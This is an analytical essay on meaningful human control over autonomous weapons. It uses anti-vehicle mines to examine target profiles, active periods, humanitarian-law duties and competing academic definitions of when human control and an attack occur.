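# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons when force comes after the human decision: anti-vehicle mines, built-in limits and humanitarian law

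## What happens between the human decision and the use of force?

An anti-vehicle mine is an explosive device that soldiers place in the ground or beside a road to destroy or immobilise a vehicle. Its targets are usually tanks and armoured personnel carriers but can include trucks, according to the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2016). The vehicle itself sets off the explosion, and the people who laid the mine may have left hours, months or years earlier.

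The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines, which armies still rely on. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, Sauer (2024) describes the Russian minefields that Ukrainian forces ran into during their 2023 offensive in the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions, where some anti-tank mines were stacked several deep. The mines did much to defeat the offensive. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland have since begun work on defensive lines that use anti-vehicle mines as a main component.

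When a mine goes off, nobody decides on that particular explosion. This makes mines a simple case of a problem that states have discussed at the United Nations since 2014 under the name of autonomous weapons. Many governments and organisations hold that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough control for the weapon's use of force to remain their own lawful and accountable act. They disagree about what this requires. People exercise most of whatever control they have over a mine before there is any target.

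### One mine, from design to clearance

A mine's designer makes the first decisions, probably without ever seeing the road where the mine ends up. A simple mine cannot recognise a tank, so the designer picks a property of tanks that a sensor can measure, usually weight. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, uses 150 kg as an indicative threshold for an anti-vehicle mine and 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine. A 150 kg threshold keeps most pedestrians from setting off the mine, but it does little to distinguish a tank from a 1,400 kg family car, which puts about 350 kg on each wheel. Article 36's earlier paper, *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), called weight "a very poor proxy for military status". The designer can find out through testing what kinds of object will set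 off the mine, but nobody can know at this stage which of them will come down a given road.

Suppose a commander expects an enemy armoured column on a particular road within the week and orders engineers to mine the road. The commander chooses the site using maps, reconnaissance and reports of who has used the road lately, but can only estimate such things as whether villagers who fled will return or how long the front will stay where it is. Much of the later harm depends on the choice of site. Article 36 found that the worst humanitarian problems arose where armed forces used anti-vehicle mines on and around road networks, because the mines struck vehicles and fear of them cut people off from places they needed to reach.

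Engineers who lay a mine by hand see the ground themselves. They may notice fresh tractor tracks or a farm gate that the map does not show, and they can report it. They can also record exactly where they put the mine. A crew that scatters mines by artillery, rocket or aircraft knows the area it aimed at but has a much rougher idea of where each mine came to rest.

Arming makes the mine able to fire. An engineer may arm it by hand, or a mechanism may do so after delivery. The mine can then normally explode without any further human decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, considers this moment very important. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because people can make the necessary legal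 assessments only before that point. Others date the attack from the moment a target triggers the weapon.

The mine then lies in the road with no further human decision about it, while the situation around it can change. The enemy column may take another route, the front may move, a ceasefire may hold, families may return and a bus service may start again. Fences fall down, and the soldiers who guard them may have to flee. The commander may hear about some of these changes, but with an ordinary mine can respond only by sending people back to remove it or by keeping drivers off the road. Article 36 points out that a sensor threshold can only approximate what its designer intended, and that the mismatch becomes more likely to produce an unintended result as time passes and more objects come into contact with the weapon.

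A driver sets off the mine, usually without knowing it is there. Article 36 calls such weapons "victim-activated". In the simplest designs, the mine detonates mechanically when the pressure on it passes a threshold. This happens whether the vehicle is a tank or a loaded minibus, and no person looks at it beforehand.

If no vehicle comes, a built-in mechanism or an exhausted battery may make the mine inoperable. Otherwise deminers have to find it. They decide where to search, often with little information from surviving records or local people. Article 36 notes that finding one anti-vehicle mine on a 10 km stretch of road is a different task from finding anti-personnel mines inside a defined minefield. On many roads, clearance teams have managed only to reduce the threat.

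### A rifle shot, a guided missile and a mine

A soldier who fires a rifle looks at a person, decides to shoot and pulls the trigger, and the bullet arrives almost at once. The soldier may miss or misjudge who the person is, but the decision is still about that person, at that place and time.

When a crew fires a guided missile at a tank it has picked out, a civilian car may pull up beside the tank during the missile's short flight. But the crew still knows what it has attacked and roughly when the missile will arrive, and it can check the area around that particular target just before launch. For this reason the ICRC does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined.

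Article 36 distinguishes between applying force to a "where and when" and applying force to a "what". With guns, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, a person chooses a time and place because they believe the target is there. With a mine, people choose a type of thing, and what the sensor detects determines the time and place of the explosion. Guided missiles that search for their own target after launch work the same way.

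The commander in the example therefore does not know when force will occur, exactly where, or against whom, all of which the rifleman knows when firing. The commander lacks this information even when the mine works perfectly.

The most obvious gap is in time. The commander expects the column within the week, but the mine may explode that evening, years later or never.

There is less uncertainty about where force will occur with a mine than with most comparable weapons, because a mine stays where it is laid and the engineers know where it can explode. But if they have laid two hundred mines, they do not know which will go off or what will be next to one when it does. The uncertainty is greater with scattered mines, and much greater with a weapon that flies around searching for targets.

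The remaining gap concerns whom the force is used against. It matters most to the law, and it widens as the other two do. When the mine is laid, the commander may have good grounds to think that only enemy vehicles use the road, but those grounds weaken the longer the mine remains able to fire. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, raises the same concern about autonomy in general, that it puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

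### Autonomous weapons, target profiles and active periods

The ICRC and a number of states use the term "autonomous weapon" for any weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as "rudimentary" autonomous weapons, though some participants in the international talks would reserve the term for complex future systems.

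Those talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a weapon can still fit this description if a person set the parameters of the target. Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that in September 2026 the treaty's member states agreed on basic elements for a definition. However, a conference in November did not open treaty negotiations, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

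Every weapon of this kind needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes it fire. The profile can be as simple as weight above a threshold, or it can be the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. The profile and the intended targets never match perfectly. A broad profile includes civilian objects, while a narrow one may fail to respond to a real tank whose readings differ slightly from those the designer expected. Article 36 concludes that commanders need to understand everything that will set off the weapon, including things they do not want to hit. They can do so only if the people who tested it looked for such things, because tests on armoured vehicles alone cannot show that the weapon strikes only armoured vehicles.

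The active period is the time when a weapon can fire without a new human decision. For a mine, it runs from arming until expiry, clearance or explosion. It can be shorter than the weapon's physical life. For example, a drone could fly for two hours but be able to strike on its own for only ten minutes of that time.

Several other weapons leave the same gap between decision and force, over very different lengths of time:

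- Naval mines lie in the water until a passing ship sets them off.
- Sensor-fuzed munitions come down over a chosen area and fire at objects whose readings resemble those of an armoured vehicle; for several models in service, Article 36 found no clear public information on whether civilian vehicles could trigger them too.
- Some loitering munitions circle over an area until their sensors detect something that fits the profile, such as an enemy radar.

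Ships and vehicles also carry defensive guns and interceptors that fire automatically at incoming missiles. The gap between the human decision and the use of force is much easier to manage with these systems, because an operator usually watches them and can stop them, and because few civilian objects resemble a missile in flight. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons in places without civilians and supervise almost all of them in real time. It says mines are the exception because armies have used them with far fewer restrictions and with unacceptable consequences for civilians.

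### The rules that apply to the commander

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. Its obligations fall on states, parties to the conflict and individuals, as the GGE on LAWS has provisionally agreed, so the law binds both the commander and the engineers. Three of its rules, all set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, recur throughout the debate on mines.

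The principle of distinction (Article 48) requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A commander who mines a road used by both tanks and buses, with mines that either can set off, risks striking them without distinction.

**Proportionality** (Article 51) prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who expects the mine to stop a column but also to hit a farm lorry has to weigh the likely deaths in the lorry against the value of stopping the column.

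The rule on precautions in attack (Article 57) requires constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and minimise incidental harm. If mining an empty track would stop the column just as well as mining the road to the market, the commander should choose the track.

These rules do not forbid every attack that may harm civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending autonomous weapons, argues that an anti-tank weapon is not unlawful just because it might mistake heavy construction vehicles for armour. It reasons that a reliable weapon makes its mistakes in predictable ways, so a commander can take them into account. This is a fair point about a weapon that searches a known area for a few minutes, but it carries less weight for a mine that may remain active for years, because a prediction about traffic goes out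 of date even when the mechanism works exactly as before. Because of this delay, the ICRC concludes that the user has to be satisfied before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and the whole active period, allowing for changes the user can reasonably foresee.

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered this debate largely through Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy that called for such control over every individual attack. Among other things, Article 36 wanted the operator to have information on the target area and on the reason for attacking any specific object. An engineer who arms a mine has the first kind of information, at least for that day, but cannot have the second, because there is no specific object yet. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute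 for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observes that the phrase then spread without the words "over individual attacks". It became unclear whether people had to control the attack, the weapon or only some of its functions. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) treats as an open question how far a person can be from an act, in distance or in time, and still have control over it.

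## Does meaningful human control require a decision at the moment of force?

Some definitions of meaningful human control require a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, which no ordinary mine allows. Other definitions accept an earlier decision if the person who made it knew enough about the weapon and where it would be used. A mine with a short active period might meet these.

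The stricter view, which calls for human control over individual attacks, came first. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked states what would count as meaningful human control over such attacks, and at what point control would cease to be meaningful. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, where meaningful human control became a major theme. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

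*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 Human Rights Watch memorandum that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counted at least nine states that mentioned the idea at that meeting and at least 27 a year later. The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the United States objected that "control" might suggest a mere tool that depends on constant human input.

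### A decision for each attack

Article 36's original test required adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome from the people responsible. Article 36 has also stated the standard more strictly, as "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack".

Human Rights Watch likewise wants people to control individual attacks, not just the overall operation. It argues that a person can feel the gravity of killing, hold back out of empathy, and weigh civilian harm against military advantage case by case. It adds that a commander who cannot prevent a weapon's actions will usually escape criminal liability for them.

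Human Rights Watch contrasts victim-activated mines with command-detonated ones, which a soldier sets off by remote control after assessing the situation. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits victim-activated anti-personnel mines but permits command-detonated ones. Human Rights Watch takes this as evidence that states already object to weapons that kill without human control. This evidence is weaker for anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not prohibit even though they are victim-activated too. The lack of a human decision therefore cannot have been the only thing that mattered to the states that wrote the treaty.

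A mine could pass a test of this kind only if laying it counted as the attack. In 2013, Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, which could support this view. But it added that control ceases to be meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. A commander who lays two hundred mines across a road for one night, to stop one column, could plausibly describe the whole field as one attack. That description is hard to believe if the mines can still go off the following spring, against traffic unrelated to the column.

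Humanitarian law does not fix how long an attack can last or how far apart its targets can be. Roff and Moyes warn that if the term "attack" comes to cover longer periods and wider areas, commanders will have too little information to predict what their weapons will do.

### Informed use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, start from how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile, yet few people would say that the pilot lacks control. From such cases they derive three components of meaningful human control:

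- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Proper design, testing and training allow them to control the weapon effectively.

None of this requires a person to be able to stop the weapon after launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed such a requirement in 2014. Its standard required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, and to have a means of aborting the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult.

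The rock is a poor comparison for a mine, however, because it lands within seconds and the thrower loses little by being unable to recall it. A mine's engineers may be well trained and its mechanism well tested, but whether they have enough information depends on how long it has to remain true. A week of scouting may be enough for a mine that is active for one night, but not for one that stays active for years.

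Horowitz and Scharre also argue that a practical definition of meaningful human control cannot exclude weapons that armed forces use without controversy. This argument covers the defensive systems that at least 30 countries have for stopping incoming missiles and rockets, but not mines, which have been controversial for decades.

Roff and Moyes look for human control before, during and after the fighting. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers can make a weapon predictable and write guidance on where to use it. During the fighting, a commander judges whether to use it in a particular place. Afterwards, there are procedures for holding people to account, and people who expect them are likely to take more care. A mine could meet the requirements for before and after the fighting fairly well, because a pressure mechanism is easy to understand and an army can establish who ordered the minefield.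 But Roff and Moyes do not accept good design as a substitute for judgement during the fighting. They want the commander who decides on the particular attack to make that judgement, and they do not accept general orders from higher up as a replacement.

They also ask for "some feature for timely intervention by either another system, process, or human". "Timely" may mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and the context. A timer might qualify as another system, since it stops the mine. But it does this at a time somebody chose beforehand, whatever happens in the meantime, so a school bus that drove over the mine on the first morning would still set it off.

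### Tracking and tracing

The accounts so far mostly list things that an operator should have. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what control is. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons for or against acting and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to processes that include machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

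**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test for tracking, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

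For a mine, the test consists of two conditional statements:

1. If an enemy tank were on the mine, the mine would explode.
2. If some other vehicle were on the mine, the mine would not explode.

A pressure mine normally satisfies the first statement and fails the second, because a loaded minibus also sets it off. Its designer has used weight much as the program used snow. The mine would fail the test even if it destroyed only tanks because nothing else used the road. It also fails when the commander's reasons change, as after a ceasefire, when the commander no longer wants to destroy tanks but the mine will still explode under one. A timer changes the mine's behaviour after a set period whether or not anyone's reasons have changed.

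Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that engineers can improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings as well as the system itself. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give the car a separate lane. Similarly, a fence and guards can keep civilians off a mined road. Together, the mine, fence and guards respond to civilian traffic in a way that the mine alone cannot, until the fence falls down or the guards leave.

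**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be too drunk to choose responsibly at the time of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive.

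This is the easier condition for a mine to meet, since a commander can learn how a pressure mechanism works in a few minutes. A mine can still fail it, because the same person must understand both what the mine will do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose the designer knows a minibus will set off the mine but assumes commanders will deal with that, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes only tanks will set it off. Neither meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call the result a responsibility gap.

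They argue that control does not have to be close to its effects in space or time. They reject the view, which they attribute to Peter Asaro and others, that an operator must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. But they also think Roorda is too confident that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough to control autonomous weapons, because commanders may not manage to assess everything those procedures require. They think a robot that could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be outside meaningful human control.

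A lawyer may find it strange that, on this account, a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon that cannot comply with the law. Both conditions are met if the commander knows this and the weapon does what the commander wants, as when a commander mines the road to a market in order to hit whatever comes along. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since they regard control as necessary for acceptable conduct but not sufficient, and such a commander would clearly be guilty.

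*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter reading, in which a system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not merely those that motivate its user. The mine on the market road does not meet this standard. This reading seems more useful here because the law protects the people at the market whether or not the commander cares about them.

### Levels of control and the power to take it back

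Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, doubt that one standard can suit every weapon. They do insist on three human roles in all cases. People must act as a safeguard when the weapon goes wrong, remain in a position where a court could hold them criminally responsible, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control this requires depends on the task, the place and the weapon's abilities. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

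1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set at the planning or activation stage, without further human involvement.

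Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions at levels 3 and 4, such as for systems that only defend against incoming missiles. They exclude level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so strict that the targeting decision is reliably the operator's own.

An ordinary mine is at level 5. It covers a very small area, but its active period is a problem even with a 48-hour timer. Amoroso and Tamburrini are already concerned about the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. They call the British Brimstone missile a borderline case. In one mode, it looks for targets inside an area that the operator has marked out, and they find a "missing link" there because the operator has not picked the targets. An earlier version worked only in this mode. The Royal Air Force found it unsuitable for its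 rules in Afghanistan and had it modified so that people could select targets. A mine has the same missing link and stays active for much longer.

Sauer defines meaningful human control by three conditions. The operator has to be able to foresee the results of using the weapon (foreseeability) and to retake control of it at any point while it operates (administrability), and can then answer for the outcome (traceability). A mine that nobody can reach fails on administrability, with or without a timer. But Sauer treats the conditions as matters of degree. He argues that a mine with better sensors and a remote off-switch would allow more control than existing mines and would therefore be preferable. This is sensible advice for choosing between two mines, but it does not establish how much control is enough. Sauer leaves open whether a mine should make itself inoperable if it loses its communications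 link. If it should, a built-in mechanism would have to disable the mine when the operator no longer could.

### The argument for deciding in advance

The most direct defence of control without a live decision comes from McFarland (2018), writing on a blog that the ICRC hosts but whose posts do not represent its position. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People write the software, or design the mechanism, that determines when a weapon fires.
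2. A weapon is an object and cannot make decisions, so it cannot take a decision away from anyone.
3. An attack with an autonomous weapon therefore still carries out a human decision, though people have made it earlier and perhaps in more general terms.
4. Meaningful control consists of whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law.
5. If the weapon's design and the limits on its use ensure this, nobody needs to decide or supervise at the moment of force.

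For a mine, the earlier decision is something like "destroy anything over 150 kg that drives along here". The first three steps convincingly explain where that rule came from, and nobody should be able to escape blame by saying that the mine decided. But a person can write a rule and still have little control over what follows from it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even someone who knows all of a software system's rules may fail to predict its behaviour, because the environment also contributes to it. With a mine, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the environment.

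*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) draws a similar distinction with the example of an archer. An expert archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull has meaningful control of the shot. If the arrow had stabilisers that returned it to the planned path, it would follow the archer's intent, but the archer would not be controlling it. McFarland would count the stabilisers as part of the archer's control. This dispute is partly about words, but it matters for the mine because its mechanism may carry out the designer's rule perfectly while destroying a vehicle that neither the designer nor the commander wanted to hit.

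McFarland acknowledges that the fourth and fifth steps are conditional. He says the law may allow people to rely on an autonomous weapon in some circumstances and require a great deal of direct involvement in others. When a reader asked what was meaningful about this kind of control, he replied that one has to assess the combined effect of live human inputs, instructions in the software and any other measures. The argument therefore shows that people can exercise control in advance, but not that they have done so with any particular mine.

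Other writers have tried to specify what the earlier decision should contain. *Meaningful human command* (2023), for instance, proposes that people draw up "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system. A directive could make it clearer who had authorised what, but it would be limited by how well the people who wrote it understood the conditions in which the weapon would operate.

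### The argument for control while it can still matter

Those who want later control argue that a person must be able to intervene late enough to take account of changes on the road. Whether an explosion is lawful depends on who is there at the time, which may have changed since the last human decision. If nobody can respond to the change, whether the mine kills soldiers or a family is a matter of luck. The legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also supports their view.

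Amoroso and Tamburrini use this kind of argument against the Dutch government, which had proposed that commanders could exercise meaningful control when planning an attack. They object that the state would then have a duty of care towards civilians that it could not fulfil, because its agents could no longer influence what happens.

The argument is strong for a mine that lasts for years. It is weaker for short periods, because a commander can deal with unforeseen changes either by keeping someone in a position to respond or by leaving less time for changes to happen. Roff and Moyes require a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. A person can sometimes meet that requirement by acting early, provided that the weapon stops working soon afterwards.

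### Two mines on the same road

Suppose the commander can choose between two versions of one mine. The first has a timer that makes it inoperable after 48 hours, and nobody can switch the mine off before then. The second has no timer. When something heavy rolls over it, a lamp lights up on an operator's console several kilometres away, and the mine explodes only if the operator presses a button. The operator cannot see the road and does not know what rolled over the mine.

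Only the mine with the operator involves a human decision at the moment of force, but it is hard to see what the decision adds. The operator has the same weight reading that would have set off the timed mine, and no means of telling a tank from a minibus. Horowitz and Scharre use almost the same example, a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, to show what does not count as meaningful control. Roff and Moyes base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises, one of which is that such a person's involvement is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the more general point that involving a human does not guarantee that the human will be effective.

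The operator still has some control over whether the mine is active, but almost none over which vehicle it destroys. If headquarters reports a ceasefire, or a bus company resumes its service, the operator can stop pressing the button, whereas the timed mine would stay active until its 48 hours were up.

The commander's control over the timed mine depends on what the commander knew beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss a more precise definition of control by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander has control over whether an outcome occurs if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without the order. Suppose the outcome is that the mine destroys an enemy vehicle and nothing else. This will not happen unless the commander orders the mine to be laid. Once the order is given, it will happen only if the next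 heavy vehicle on the road belongs to the enemy. That may be true in nearly every way the next two days could go if scouts have watched the road, the villagers have left and the column is a day away, but not if the commander is guessing about the traffic.

A commander with good information may therefore have more control over the timed mine than the operator has over the other one, so a decision at the moment of force is not sufficient for meaningful control. It is harder to settle whether such a decision is necessary. Even with good information, a family may drive home after 30 hours, and nobody will be able to spare them. Anyone who thinks control must extend to that particular car will reject the timed mine, and Human Rights Watch's reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Those who think it is enough to control the overall risk can accept the mine if the road and the period are chosen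 to keep that risk low.

### Can a demand for control do harm?

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions should serve as a floor for any definition of meaningful human control. She wants states to reject definitions that prioritize human control even when it puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk. For example, a precision-guided munition may leave less for people to do than a piloted bomber, but it is often more accurate and so kills fewer bystanders.

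In the case of the two mines, Crootof's floor counts against a rule that any live operator would satisfy. An army could comply with such a rule by replacing the timer with the lamp and the button, and civilians might then be in danger for months instead of two days. But the floor does not show that the timed mine is acceptable, which depends on what the commander would have used instead and how many civilians each option would put at risk.

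Roff and Moyes worry about the opposite danger, that states required only to comply with existing law may reinterpret words such as "attack" until the law no longer requires much human judgement. Control would then be needed to protect the floor itself. Horowitz and Scharre identify a more basic disagreement. Some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the law, while others see it as an additional requirement that even a lawful weapon could fail. Crootof's floor fits easily with the first view. On the second view, a mine expected to cause very little civilian harm might still be unacceptable because nobody had decided on the deaths it caused.

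A more recent criticism is that the phrase "meaningful human control" has held up the talks. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that "meaningful" is too vague, because some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger and others think an engineer can exercise control through code written years earlier. He also finds it too passive, since an army could claim meaningful control if it had a responsible chain of command and an off-switch that nobody ever touches. He suggests "mindful" control instead, under which the user is present, conscious and undistracted. He cites Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who similarly proposes "meaningful human deliberation".

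There are two older replies to the charge of vagueness. Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" was only meant to mark a gap that policymakers had to fill. Crootof thinks the vagueness can be useful, because states often agree on a general principle first and work out its content later. The existing ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons is also imprecise, but it still rules out the extreme cases. These replies were more persuasive in 2016 than they are after another decade of talks, although United Nations drafts now use a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

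Holland Michel's complaint about passivity is more useful for mines, since an off-switch is little use if nobody is watching the road. But his own term has the same problem with timing. An engineer can be fully attentive while laying a mine, but a vehicle may arrive after everyone has left. States that adopted his term would still have to decide whether attention on the day of laying is enough.

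## What must the person who places the weapon decide, and answer for?

Humanitarian law protects civilians mainly through rules on "attacks". A commander who mines a road has to follow these rules, but it is not obvious when they apply, because the mine may explode long after the engineers who laid it have left. If the attack takes place when they lay the mine, the commander must comply that day, with whatever information is available. If it takes place when a vehicle arrives, the rules apply when the commander's side may have nobody watching the road.

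### When does the attack happen?

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and it counts violence used in defence as well as in offence. A defensive minefield can therefore be an attack, but the definition does not fix when an attack begins or ends. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that has worked with the ICRC on autonomous weapons, drew attention to this gap in a 2021 report and found that states had not yet discussed it in detail. A mine offers at least four possible starting points:

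| Starting point | Who could apply the rules at that moment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lay the mine | The commander and the engineers | They must do the checking and weighing before they leave, and much of it is forecasting |
| The mine arms | The engineers, if they arm it by hand; nobody, if a mechanism arms a scattered mine after it lands | With scattered mines, the last chance to apply the rules comes before the crew fires |
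| A vehicle comes close enough to be in danger | Usually nobody | The army could argue that laying the mine was only preparation |
| The mine explodes | Usually nobody | The army could make the same argument, and civilians would have the least protection beforehand |

The 1987 Red Cross *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, by Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, discusses whether laying mines is an attack. It records a "general feeling", during an earlier enquiry, that a mine amounts to an attack once it puts somebody in direct danger. Case Matrix Network reproduces the passage in a digest of materials on proving war crimes.

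On this view, an attack can begin before anything explodes, but laying a mine is not always an attack. A mine on a busy road endangers people as soon as it is armed, while one on a snowbound mountain pass may endanger nobody until spring. SIPRI leaves open whether direct danger begins when soldiers lay the mine or when a person or vehicle approaches it.

The main treaty on the use of mines, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, points more clearly to the earlier moment. It repeats much of Additional Protocol I's ban on "indiscriminate attacks", but bans "indiscriminate use" instead, defined as "any placement" of a mine that breaks certain rules. SIPRI suggests that the drafters may have regarded using a mine as equivalent to attacking. For other autonomous weapons, the nearest equivalent to placement would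 be activation. A possible exception is a weapon that a crew activates far from its area of operation and that begins to look for targets only once it arrives.

The United States took a different position in 2019, telling the GGE on LAWS that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack and that a single firing might be only part of one. This is reasonable for a ship's defensive gun, which sailors may leave switched on for weeks without its firing. It is less convincing for a mine, because engineers who have left a minefield usually cannot deactivate the mines, while sailors can still switch off the gun.

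The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. If three of two hundred mines explode, there have been three attacks, which all began on the afternoon when the engineers armed the field. Oddly, this means that whether the engineers began an attack that afternoon depends on whether a vehicle turns up later. The ICRC's reading is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place, which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took from the Red Cross commentary in its 2003 judgment against the general Stanislav Galić. But the reading has a large practical advantage, because it requires people to make the legal judgements while they still can and keeps the attack open until the explosion.

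Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the point at which an attack starts matters less than it first appears. A commander who orders a minefield to destroy tanks is planning attacks, even if they come later.

When the attack ends makes more difference. If it ends once the engineers leave, nobody has an attack left to call off. SIPRI suggests that an attack might instead last as long as somebody is in direct danger. It could then end when the weapon destroys itself, when a person deactivates it or when it stops searching for targets. For a mine on a road in use, the attack would continue until the mine expires, is cleared or explodes. SIPRI also distinguishes a suspended attack from a new one, because a new attack presumably needs a fresh legal assessment. If engineers made their mines safe during a truce and re-armed them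 a month later, they could not simply rely on what they had known about the traffic before the truce.

### What can the commander settle before leaving?

Article 57's duty to verify the target is hard to apply to a mine, because a mine has no particular target when the engineers lay it. The commander can only find out who uses the road. The ICRC says that this information must be up to date when the attack is launched, and that collection should continue during the attack where feasible.

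*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) defends the lawfulness of autonomous weapons but sets a fairly demanding standard for their use. If an outside source of information would measurably improve identification, and using it is militarily feasible, the attacker may not send the weapon out alone. The article gives the example of using a drone to narrow down where enemy forces are before launching the weapon. Similarly, a commander could have a drone watch a road for a day before engineers mine it, but the results would go out of date.

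The commander must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and makes this choice almost entirely before the mines are laid. Schmitt and Thurnher consider it the key to the controversy over autonomous weapons. They regard an autonomous weapon as unlawful in an attack if a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, be as likely to succeed and not put its operator at significant risk. On their view, a commander who could stop the column equally well and with less civilian harm by using a missile crew on a hillside would have to use the crew, unless the position was too dangerous.

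The ICRC adds that an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the limits of the weapon it chose. Suppose the commander says that nobody could have spared the minibus because a mine goes off without an order. This is no defence if the missile crew was available and could have held its fire. The same duty applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons. If only one lets a person intervene quickly, the ICRC thinks the law may in some circumstances require that one.

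Under a related rule, when several objectives would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander who can stop the column at either of two crossings should therefore find out which one the villagers use.

Finally, the commander must refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. The commander judges this beforehand, so the attack's lawfulness does not depend on its result. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. If five would not have been excessive, the attacker has not broken the rule.

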